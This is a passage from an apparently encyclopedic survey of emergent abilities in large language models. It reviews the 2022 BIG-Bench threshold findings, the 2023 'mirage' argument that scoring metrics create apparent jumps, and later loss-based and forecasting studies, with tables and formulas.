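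Each point on the graphs is one model, with its score on the vertical axis and its training compute in FLOPs (floating-point operations) on the horizontal axis, spaced by powers of ten. Most of the tests used few-shot prompts, which give the model a few solved examples before the question and involve no further training. Wei and colleagues redrew the graphs with parameter count on the horizontal axis and got similar shapes. For MMLU they also tried perplexity, a transformed version of the loss, measured on Wikipedia articles, and the curves again looked similar. Wei and colleagues suggested treating emergent abilities as a function of many correlated variables.

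### Where the scores left the floor

The best-known graph shows scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, from a collection of more than 200 tests called BIG-Bench. GPT-3 and LaMDA score close to zero as training compute increases by several powers of ten. GPT-3's score then rises at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, in the model with 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA's at about 10<sup>23</sup>, in the model with 68 billion. Scores for unscrambling words and for turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling rise at around the same model sizes.

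On other tests, only larger models beat chance. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, and models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers truthfully, and its makers picked questions that GPT-3 got wrong. No size of GPT-3 beat chance on it, but the largest Gopher did. Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models stayed at chance, and only PaLM with 540 billion parameters rose above it.

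The table sets the last model near chance beside the next one up, with the ratio between their training compute.

| Test | Family | Last model near chance | Next model up | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5 |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 |
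| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 |

The spacing between models limits how precisely a graph can show where a threshold lies. There is no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so a score that rose steadily across that range would produce the same two points as one that jumped at 100 billion. The larger model is far better at MMLU, but these points can't show whether the improvement was abrupt.

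Most of the rise in GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition falls in the wide gap between its two largest models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the accuracies that Ganguli and colleagues reported as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Arithmetic looks like the exception because the score starts to rise between two models that differ in size only by a factor of two, but that first increase is small.

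The thresholds also occur at very different scales. Wei and colleagues listed about two dozen, some for techniques and others for tests. The lowest is for the "scratchpad", a technique that trains a model to write out its intermediate results. It helped with eight-digit addition in models with only 40 million parameters. The highest is for PaLM on the Word in Context test, at about 28,000 times as much training compute. "Large" in the definition of an emergent ability therefore means large for the particular task.

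The Word in Context test provides the best evidence for the view that scale itself matters. When GPT-3 failed the test, its developers suspected the cause was that it reads text in only one direction, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. PaLM also reads in one direction, but it scored above chance once it was large enough. Anyone who extrapolated from GPT-3's flat scores or accepted its developers' explanation would not have predicted this.

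### Sorting 210 tasks by hand

Two of the paper's authors went through all 210 BIG-Bench tasks to find out how common such jumps were. They labelled a task emergent if performance was near random up to a certain scale and well above random after it, "as opposed to smoothly increasing". This criterion is stricter than the paper's one-sentence definition, which doesn't mention suddenness.

The two labellers used no numerical cut-off. They acknowledged that "near random" was subjective, argued that any formula would contain the same subjective choices, and published the full list so that others could check it. It contains:

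- 67 emergent tasks, of which 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM
- 58 tasks on which scores rose smoothly
- 45 tasks on which no model beat chance
- 40 tasks that fitted none of these groups, for instance because the results were too noisy

About a third of the tasks showed the pattern and nearly as many improved smoothly, so jumps were common but not the normal way for a score to rise.

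The labels don't match the boundaries between skills very well. "Modified arithmetic" is labelled emergent, while five versions of "simple arithmetic" are labelled smooth. The task called just "arithmetic" is in the leftover group, with a note that it emerged at 1 billion parameters. A task about the periodic table is on the smooth list, yet Berti and colleagues report that BIG-Bench's creators had rated it among the tasks with a marked breakthrough. Two other labellers would probably have reached a somewhat different count.

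Wei and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the keywords that BIG-Bench's contributors had attached to their tasks, but found no clear trend. The keywords with the highest shares of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low shares, which surprised the researchers because arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples of emergence. On MMLU, scores improved most in the humanities and social sciences between the second-largest and largest models, and least in science and mathematics.

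### The paper's own checks on the scoring

Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection that the scoring rule creates the jump. They wrote that exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and they ran two checks for this.

One check compared the loss with the score on six tasks considered emergent for LaMDA. On all six, the loss fell even where the score was flat. On the three tasks where the model wrote out its answer, the loss curve also bent at the point where the score began to rise sharply, so a change appears there under either measure.

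The other three tasks were multiple choice, where a falling loss is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. Suppose a small model puts 99% of its probability on one of two options, chosen at random. It is right half the time, and its average loss is 2.3. A larger model that gives each option 50% is also at chance, but its loss is 0.69. The loss has dropped by more than two-thirds, even though neither model's probabilities carry any information about which option is correct.

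Something like this seems to have happened. Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options improved together, and explained that larger models give fewer extreme probabilities. The two averages separated only at a certain scale, which is where accuracy rose. (One of these tasks has just 32 questions, so a single answer moves the score by three percentage points.)

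For the second check, Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks with written answers, using measures that give partial credit. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an answer shares with the correct one, and BLEURT, which estimates how similar the two are in meaning. The sharp rise appeared under every measure. This is good evidence for answers several words long. Berti and colleagues also list arithmetic among the tasks that jumped under partial credit, but the evidence is weaker there, because a one-number answer has only one word to match. Wei and colleagues left out word unscrambling because partial credit by the word makes no sense for that task.

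Wei and colleagues concluded that scores without partial credit are "at best an incomplete explanation", mainly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model picks an option instead of writing a long answer that could be partly right. They added that a jump in final answers does not explain why the intermediate steps improved when they did. The argument from classification is not decisive, since multiple-choice accuracy is also all-or-nothing on each question, and critics rescored some of the same tasks in 2023 with that in mind. Still, Wei and colleagues had found steady improvement even where scores were flat a year before the "mirage" paper, and did not think that it explained the jumps away.

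### Thresholds that move between families

The arithmetic graph allows a direct comparison between two model families. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA used almost exactly the same training compute, 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, but only GPT-3's score had begun to rise. Something other than the amount of compute produced GPT-3's lead, which was modest at that size.

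PaLM gives stronger evidence. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, its 62-billion-parameter version beat chance, while GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. PaLM 62B was also trained with slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. The tasks include spotting anachronisms, guessing a film from emojis and answering questions in Persian. All 14 are among the 42 tasks that the labellers listed as emerging only with PaLM, so being bigger than earlier models cannot explain a third of that list.

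Wei and colleagues' suggested explanations were better training data, with more code and more languages, and design differences such as splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody had tested these explanations one at a time, because retraining a model of that size for each would have cost too much. Wei and colleagues also cited a case in which a short extra round of training with a different objective was enough to bring out several BIG-Bench abilities.

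The threshold for instruction following fell even further. The first team to train models on written instructions found that this hurt performance in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion. The next team saw a benefit at 11 billion. A third, which also trained on human feedback, produced a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose answers human raters preferred to those of much larger models. Because of shifts like these, Wei and colleagues declined to treat a threshold as a fixed property of an ability. A larger model may have an ability that a smaller one in the same family lacks, but a small model from one family can also have an ability that a larger model from another lacks.

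### The same tests on recent small models

Small models now handle most of the arithmetic that once marked a threshold. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on about 320,000 additions with sums below 1,000, and it got 99% right. Results for subtraction vary more. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored almost 100% on addition but about 57% on subtraction. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that four other models, three of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters, scored at least 99.5% on subtraction problems that had positive three-digit answers and needed no borrowing. Even in subtraction, a model can pass the threshold on one set of questions and still make many mistakes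 on another.

Models have also improved on Word in Context, but by less. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) built a new version of the test in case models had seen the original during training. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 56% and 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Human reviewers traced many of the apparent errors to ambiguous labels or to models drawing finer distinctions than the annotators had, such as separating a club that people join for sport from one that takes administrative decisions. GPT-3's failure may therefore have been partly due to the vagueness of the question.

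MMLU has changed most. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a model with 0.6 billion parameters scores 53% and one with 1.7 billion scores 63%. Gemma-3-1B, between them in size, scores 26%, about what guessing would give. The number of parameters therefore doesn't determine which side of the threshold a model falls on.

Training compute may still matter as much as it did in 2022. One of Qwen3's three training stages used about 5 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for all of GPT-3's training. By the usual approximation, that stage alone brought the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, more than was used to train the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher model, which scored at chance. The number of parameters at the MMLU threshold has fallen more than tenfold since Chinchilla, whose 7.1-billion-parameter model was still at chance. But the gap in training compute between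 the Gopher models was so wide that the Qwen3 score is compatible with the compute threshold not having moved since Gopher.

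## The explanation from the choice of metric, 2023

In the "mirage" paper, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to explain the jumps reported in 2022 without assuming any sudden change in the models. They proposed that models get steadily better at each token as they grow, and that a jump appears when researchers use a scoring rule that gives credit only when the whole answer is right. A lesser cause, they said, is that a test with too few questions misses a small model's rare successes, so the model scores zero.

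The creators of BIG-Bench had already noticed that accuracy on a task can jump while the loss changes gradually, and Wei and colleagues had tested the idea and judged it incomplete. The mirage paper added a formula and testable predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award for it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### From loss per token to exact match

The formula starts from a scaling law. Suppose that a model with N parameters has an average loss ℓ on each token of the correct answer, and that

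$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

This formula is the power law of Kaplan and colleagues with the minus sign moved into the exponent. The constant c is the model size at which the loss equals 1. The formula lets the loss approach zero, which suits arithmetic because a sum has only one right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues chose a power law for illustration and did not insist on that exact form.

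The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so undoing the logarithm gives the probability p of getting one token right:

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)} = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L}, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

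The second quantity approximates the token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to change, insert or delete to correct the answer. The table compares the two scores for four models. The model sizes are based on an assumed α of −0.5.

| Probability of each correct token | Model size (smallest = 1) | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
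|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 183 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The second model gets, on average, one fewer token wrong per five-token answer than the first, and its exact-match score is 14 percentage points higher. The third model also gets one fewer token wrong than the second, but its score is 42 points higher. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might think something special had happened to the third model.

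Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. For example, a forgotten carry can make two digits wrong at once. If the five tokens of an answer always succeeded or failed together, a model with p = 0.7 would score 0.7 on exact match instead of 0.17, and most of the effect would disappear.

The exact-match formula also holds under a weaker assumption than independent errors, though. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the question and the correct tokens before it. This product is the probability of that token sequence in any language model, whether or not its errors are independent, so they have to assume only that the loss on every token of the answer falls with the same exponent.

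### Where the threshold falls

The formula also predicts the size at which exact match reaches one half. Setting p<sup>L</sup> equal to ½ and taking logarithms gives

$$L\left(\frac{N^*}{c}\right)^{\alpha} = \ln 2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N^* = c\left(\frac{L}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/|\alpha|}$$

With |α| = 0.5, the threshold N* grows with the square of the answer length, so an answer twice as long needs a model four times as large. The threshold also depends on the score at which a researcher counts the ability as present. A cutoff of 5% instead of 50% puts the threshold at a model about 19 times smaller.

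Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, prove a similar result for answers with k fields that must all be right. This requirement multiplies the threshold by k<sup>1/α</sup>, where their α is positive. They also tested a group of current models on such tasks. The exact score stayed near zero until a single model crossed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly.

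Alpay and Alakkad add that requiring more fields sharpens the jump. Whether it does depends on the horizontal axis. Plotted against p, the curve p<sup>L</sup> does bend more sharply for longer answers. But the graphs of 2022 have the logarithm of scale on that axis, and writing the formula in terms of N* shows what happens there:

$$p^{L} = 2^{-(N^*/N)^{|\alpha|}}$$

The answer length appears only in N*, so a longer answer shifts the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper. With |α| = 0.5, raising the score from 10% to 90% takes a 480-fold increase in parameters, whether the answer has one token or a thousand.

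This makes the threshold quite unlike a phase transition. The block of cold spins had a steeper curve for every spin added, and approached a true step. Adding tokens only moves the threshold to larger models, so no limit of long answers turns the curve into a step at any finite size. (Against p there is a limiting step, but it lies at p = 1, which no finite model reaches.)

The shift also means that the "smooth" and "sudden" curves have the same shape. The share of correct tokens is p, which is p<sup>L</sup> with L = 1, so it follows the same S-curve further to the left. It looks gentler because even the smallest models tested are already partway up the curve.

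The steepness comes from the exponent α, which the scoring rule does not affect. The three-digit addition scores reported by Ganguli and colleagues allow a rough estimate of α. GPT-3 scored 1% at 6.7 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion. Fitting the formula to those two scores gives |α| ≈ 0.9 and a forecast of 79% for the model with 175 billion parameters, which scored 80%. Because the two small scores are rounded, the forecast could be anywhere from 68% to 88%, but the jump is still about what the formula implies.

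An exponent of 0.9, however, is about twelve times the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for text in general. If the formula is right, GPT-3's loss on addition fell far faster with model size than its loss on ordinary text did, and the choice of metric can't explain why.

### GPT-3's arithmetic with other scores and more questions

Schaeffer and colleagues queried four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs. These errors fell gradually as the models grew, and longer answers had more errors, roughly in proportion to their length, as the formula predicts.

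Four models give little evidence that a curve is smooth. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the experiment doesn't show what happens between them. The same gap weakened the 2022 case for sudden jumps.

They also changed the number of questions. A test with 100 questions can't record a score between 0% and 1%. In the table, the smallest model gets a ten-token answer right about once in a thousand tries, so a 100-question test would give it zero about nine times out of ten. The test would need around 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording even one success. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, all four models scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. This is the most convincing result in the paper because it keeps the original scoring rule.

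Hu and colleagues went further by giving models more attempts at each question. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until one or two are correct, or until it reaches a limit of around 100,000 attempts. Dividing successes by attempts estimates the success rate. They used sampling because they usually couldn't calculate the success rate directly from the model's probabilities, since a model can spell the same answer with different tokens and many questions have several acceptable answers. Small models had success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero, and the rates rose steadily with size.

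One of their tasks was guessing a film from emojis, which Wei and colleagues had listed as emerging only with PaLM. A model that names the right film once in 100,000 attempts is too unreliable to use. But if that rate doubles with each model, it can help estimate the next model's rate, which would be impossible from a row of zeros.

Berti and colleagues are not persuaded by the GPT-3 results. They find the rescored curves irregular at several answer lengths, and they object that the claimed match with the formula has no error bounds or statistical tests. They also doubt that counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. This would be a strong objection to grading arithmetic by wrong tokens, but Schaeffer and colleagues used the count to test whether errors become rarer gradually, and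 the size of each error doesn't matter for that.

Berti and colleagues' objection to the graph with extra questions is better. The graph's vertical axis is logarithmic, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. For answers of three to five digits, accuracy still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model, and they ask whether that isn't a significant jump. It is, and the formula predicts one. The extra questions removed the appearance that small models can't do the task at all, but they didn't remove the steep rise, so the mirage paper exaggerates when it says that the abilities "evaporate".

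### What users want from an answer

Wei, who led the 2022 paper, replied in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and wouldn't help test whether a model can add. Researchers also tend to improve whatever a benchmark rewards, so it should reward the behaviour people want.

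Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this, listing as a limitation that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences and that they know of no studies on whether human judgement itself has thresholds. But a preference for exact answers doesn't show that a model changed suddenly. Windows on Theory's blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the model to an athlete in training. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply at some point. Both descriptions are accurate, and a race organiser would care about the second.

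The same post gives a better reason to take exact match seriously. In many real tasks, especially long chains of reasoning, a single wrong step can ruin everything after it. The task then sets the number of steps, rather than the examiner. A program that crashes on its ninth line fails even if every other line is correct. In such cases, the formula describes how useful the model is as well as how researchers score it.

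Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues on philosophical grounds that switching to a continuous metric doesn't change the fact that a model has gained an ability. He thinks it would be unfortunate if the steepness of a curve decided whether the ability was emergent. Anderson would presumably have agreed, since the crystals he discussed could grow slowly. The mirage paper's evidence concerns only sharpness and unpredictability, so it does little to rule out emergence that doesn't depend on them.

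### BIG-Bench and the multiple-choice tests

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query most of the other model families, so they analysed published scores. If metrics cause the jumps, they reasoned, the jumps should cluster under particular metrics, regardless of the task or the model. In the hand-labelled 2022 list of emergent tasks, jumps appeared under only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of the jumps came under two of these, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

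That percentage needs to be compared with the share of BIG-Bench tasks that use these two metrics. If most do, most of the jumps would fall under them whatever the cause. Comparing several metrics on the same task would be fairer. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and they take the lack of jumps under the other metrics as support for their view.

They also searched for jumps automatically, using an "emergence score" that the creators of BIG-Bench had proposed. Leaving aside its sign, which shows whether scores rose or fell, it is

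$$E = \frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

where y<sub>i</sub> is the test score of the i-th model in order of size. The formula divides the total range of the curve by its typical step. At most five of the 39 metrics had any curves that this search flagged as possibly emergent. Berti and colleagues object that the cutoff for E, which was 100, is too strict. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a typical step of 10, so E is only 8.5, though most people would see a jump. To reach 100, a curve needs about half its steps to be smaller than a hundredth of its range. The search therefore finds long flat stretches followed by a leap, and misses less extreme cases.

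Another worry was that, with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, some curves would probably look like jumps by chance. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures multiply to about 88,000.) This concern is reasonable for tasks with a few dozen questions, but chance is a less plausible explanation for the rise in arithmetic, because both GPT-3 and LaMDA showed it.

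LaMDA's outputs on BIG-Bench were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. For tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy seemed to jump, they plotted the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. According to Berti and colleagues, this test covered only three tasks, and one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had not shown a jump under the original metric.

A smoothly improving Brier score is also ambiguous, for the same reason as a falling loss on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses between two options with 99% confidence has an average Brier score of 0.98, where lower is better. One that gives each option 50% scores 0.5, though it is no better at picking the right answer. Other researchers have since found thresholds under the Brier score too.

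Multiple-choice tests raise a deeper problem for the explanation. The formula for written answers gives an S-curve for the average score, but the multiple-choice rule only explains a step on a single question. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a simple case where a hidden score grows in proportion to the logarithm of scale and the model succeeds once the score passes a threshold. But a benchmark's average jumps only if many questions have similar thresholds, which an all-or-nothing rule doesn't ensure.

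The mirage paper is more successful against the partial-credit check that Wei and colleagues made in 2022, in which jumps still appeared under BLEU and ROUGE. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these scores are far from proportional to the number of correct tokens. BLEU takes a geometric mean of the matches for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so it is zero for any answer without a matching run of four. Even a perfect answer of three words can score zero. In their simulations, both scores dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. A jump under BLEU or ROUGE could therefore still come from the metric, which makes the 2022 check weaker than it seemed. Their analysis doesn't cover BLEURT, the score based on meaning, which had also jumped on the same tasks.

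### Producing jumps in vision networks

In their last experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues reversed the procedure and tried to produce jumps by choosing the metric. They used image networks, in which, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues first trained small networks called autoencoders, which compress a photograph into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a score, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. For certain cutoffs, the larger networks seemed to suddenly acquire the ability to rebuild images. In two further experiments, networks classified handwritten characters and digits. Accuracy on single images improved gradually, but when a network got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly, the curve resembled the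 published jumps.

These experiments prove that a metric can turn steady progress into a sudden jump in scores. They can't prove that this happened in any particular language model, because a real change in the model could produce the same curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their claim between versions. In the preprint, they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the conference version, they wrote that it is "possibly responsible for some" of the claimed ones, and that the paper should not be read as denying that language models can have emergent abilities. The later wording has held up better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all.

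In Wei's reply, scores on some tasks fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. The simple formula can't produce this pattern because it makes p always rise with N, which means exact match can never fall. Something other than the scoring rule must be involved, such as a misleading shortcut that medium-sized models learn and larger ones overcome. Scores on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions might also change oddly if models get worse at one kind while improving at the other.

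### Explaining a jump and forecasting one

As a practical test of the explanation, Wei also asked whether a smooth score measured on small models could predict when exact match would rise in a large one. Wei wrote that this would be "very significant", but had seen no substantial evidence of it in 2023. GPT-4's loss was predictable from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but Wei wrote that other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

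In a discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, a critic put the complaint more sharply. The critic argued that researchers chose accuracy before they knew how scores would change with scale, whereas the smooth alternatives came afterwards, a different one for each type of task. Someone who already knows the results, the critic said, can always find a metric that makes them look smooth. A defender answered that giving partial credit for nearly correct answers is a natural idea, and predicted that most benchmarks would keep showing progress without jumps under the same two metrics, token edit distance and the Brier score. The critic asked what had been successfully predicted with these metrics so far, though later results can at least test the defender's prediction.

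The retrospective forecast of 79% for GPT-3's addition is open to the same complaint, because the formula dates from after the scores. Hu and colleagues made a forecast in advance. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to predict how the largest would do at writing code. Taking logarithms twice turns their formula for the success rate P into a straight line:

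$$\ln(-\ln P) = \ln k - \alpha \ln N$$

Here α is positive, and k is the sum of a constant for each token of the answer. A longer answer raises the line without changing its slope, which is another form of the sideways shift. Extending the line before training the model gave a prediction for its code-writing score that was off by 0.05%.

Hu and colleagues accept the mirage paper's case for measuring small success rates more finely but reject its case for changing the metric. They argue that a different score can't explain a sudden rise in the one people care about. Their result supports them, since they forecast the success rate itself. It also partly answers Wei, though a model with 2.4 billion parameters is small, and PassUntil works only when random guessing almost never succeeds.

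Multiple-choice tests don't meet that condition. In 2024, a year after the mirage paper, its first author, Schaeffer, and colleagues published a paper on why scores on these tests were still hard to forecast. They traced much of the difficulty to the wrong options, since the right one has to receive more probability than any of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict how probability will shift among particular wrong answers, as well as how much the right one will gain. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that scaling laws for the wrong options might be achievable.

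For open-ended tasks, the forecaster may not know what to put into the formula. The Windows on Theory post observes that people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. Someone could then predict a future model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks the model could do.

Some tasks don't fit the formula even when measured finely enough. Hu and colleagues found several on which the success rate rose smoothly but faster and faster, so the line in their graph bent downwards instead of staying straight. They tested whether the need for several reasoning steps could explain the bend, and ruled that out. They hypothesize instead that the models contain several competing circuits for the same task and that better ones take over as the models grow.

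## Changes that remain under continuous scores, 2024 to 2026

If a scoring rule causes a jump, the jump should disappear under a continuous score. From 2024, several groups tested this prediction, and some changes remained. The groups did not all measure the same change, and people often treat three different claims as one.

Suppose the small models in a family can't add and the large ones can. One claim about this change is that the score stays flat and then rises steeply as models get larger, even on a continuous metric. A second is that if researchers trained each size of model many times, the share of copies that learned to add would jump from near zero to near one as size increased. A third is that the internal mechanism changes, for example from recalling memorised sums to carrying digits.

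One of these claims can be true without the others. The score can jump between two individual models even if the share of copies that succeed rises gradually with size. A new mechanism can also form slowly and improve the score suddenly once it outweighs the old one. *From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes emergence caused by the metric from emergence that reflects a mechanism, and recommends testing any claim with other metrics, prompts and subsets of questions, and by looking inside the model. It also matters whether the change occurs as models get larger, as their loss falls or as a single model trains.

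### Scores plotted against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against loss instead of model size. They reasoned that loss better indicates how much a model has learned, since developers can train a small model on a lot of text or a large one on little. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested each on twelve benchmarks roughly every 43 billion tokens.

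On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the English original and Chinese translation of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The probability also started to rise only once the loss was below the threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but they argued that this wasn't progress on the task, because a model that is only guessing can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident. With four options, only scores below 0.75 show progress, and the models scored below 0.75 only after passing the threshold.

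They raised the same objection to the Brier scores that the mirage paper had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. They suspected that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the scores by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the graph is evidence for a threshold. But this is a guess about another group's calculations, and the new MMLU scores are better evidence. They count against the LessWrong prediction that most benchmarks would show no jumps under the Brier score, though MMLU is only one prominent exception.

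"Jump" is too strong a word for what happens at a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues themselves write that performance "gradually climbs" after the threshold. Their formula for performance, rescaled so that guessing earns 0, is

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f increases as the loss falls. If f starts from zero, the curve has a corner at the threshold but no gap. Even a corner is hard to distinguish from a gentle bend. With 14,042 questions, the accuracy of a guessing model on MMLU has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and with C-Eval's 1,346 questions it is about 1.2 points. A slow improvement of less than a point could go unnoticed on either test. Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match, so the metric explanation remains open there.

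Du and colleagues think that the four late benchmarks are just harder. Learning how to answer multiple-choice questions does not seem to explain the delay, because scores on the reading test RACE, which has a similar format, improved from the start. The word problems have a different format, and their threshold was also near 2.2.

### Models of different size with the same loss

Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss. On trivia questions, for example, their scores were indistinguishable at a loss of about 2.0. Du and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against training compute instead, the curves for different sizes separated on most tasks. They therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with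 higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If the amount of data is fixed and the loss follows a power law above a floor L<sub>∞</sub>, models pass the threshold at

$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

where N<sub>0</sub> and α are constants of the scaling law. Because α is small, a slightly different threshold loss means a very different size. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, which has no floor, reaching a loss of 2.1 instead of 2.2 takes about 1.8 times as many parameters.

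All these models shared one training corpus, which is the main weakness of the result. Loss depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens, so the figure of 2.2 does not apply to other models, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. They also examined two public families, LLaMA and Pythia, and found that most points within each family fell on one curve per task. Neither family could confirm the thresholds, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and LLaMA's developers had not published the necessary results. The evidence for a threshold near 2.2 therefore comes only from three long training runs, which also showed turning points on three BIG-Bench tasks.

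Later studies tested how far the rule "same loss, same score" extends. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the training data largely determines how a model's loss on its training text translates into its loss on other tests, while even drastic changes of architecture matter little. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve across model sizes and several ways of expanding the training data. For harder benchmarks such as GSM8K, where small models score near chance, the paper replaced accuracy with a measure of how well the model predicts the text of the correct answer. That is sensible for forecasting, but the results therefore can't confirm a threshold in accuracy.

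The rule can fail when the training method changes, a case Du and colleagues had not tested. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Some models with similar losses performed differently on later tasks, and sometimes the model with the lower loss did worse. *Nexus* (2026) describes a training method designed to improve scores while leaving the loss nearly unchanged. Within one training recipe, though, there is good evidence that model size affects performance mainly through loss.

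### A sharp average from opposing trends

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, didn't depend on one training corpus. They tested 56 public models from 19 families and plotted the results against training compute. Their continuous score for each question was

$$-(1 - p)^2$$

where p is the share of probability on the correct option after rescaling. Unlike the Brier score, it ignores how the wrong options divide the rest. On MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic, the average still rose sharply past a threshold. On questions in Persian, it rose smoothly, so for that task the metric explanation looks right. The other two results support the claim that scores jump with scale.

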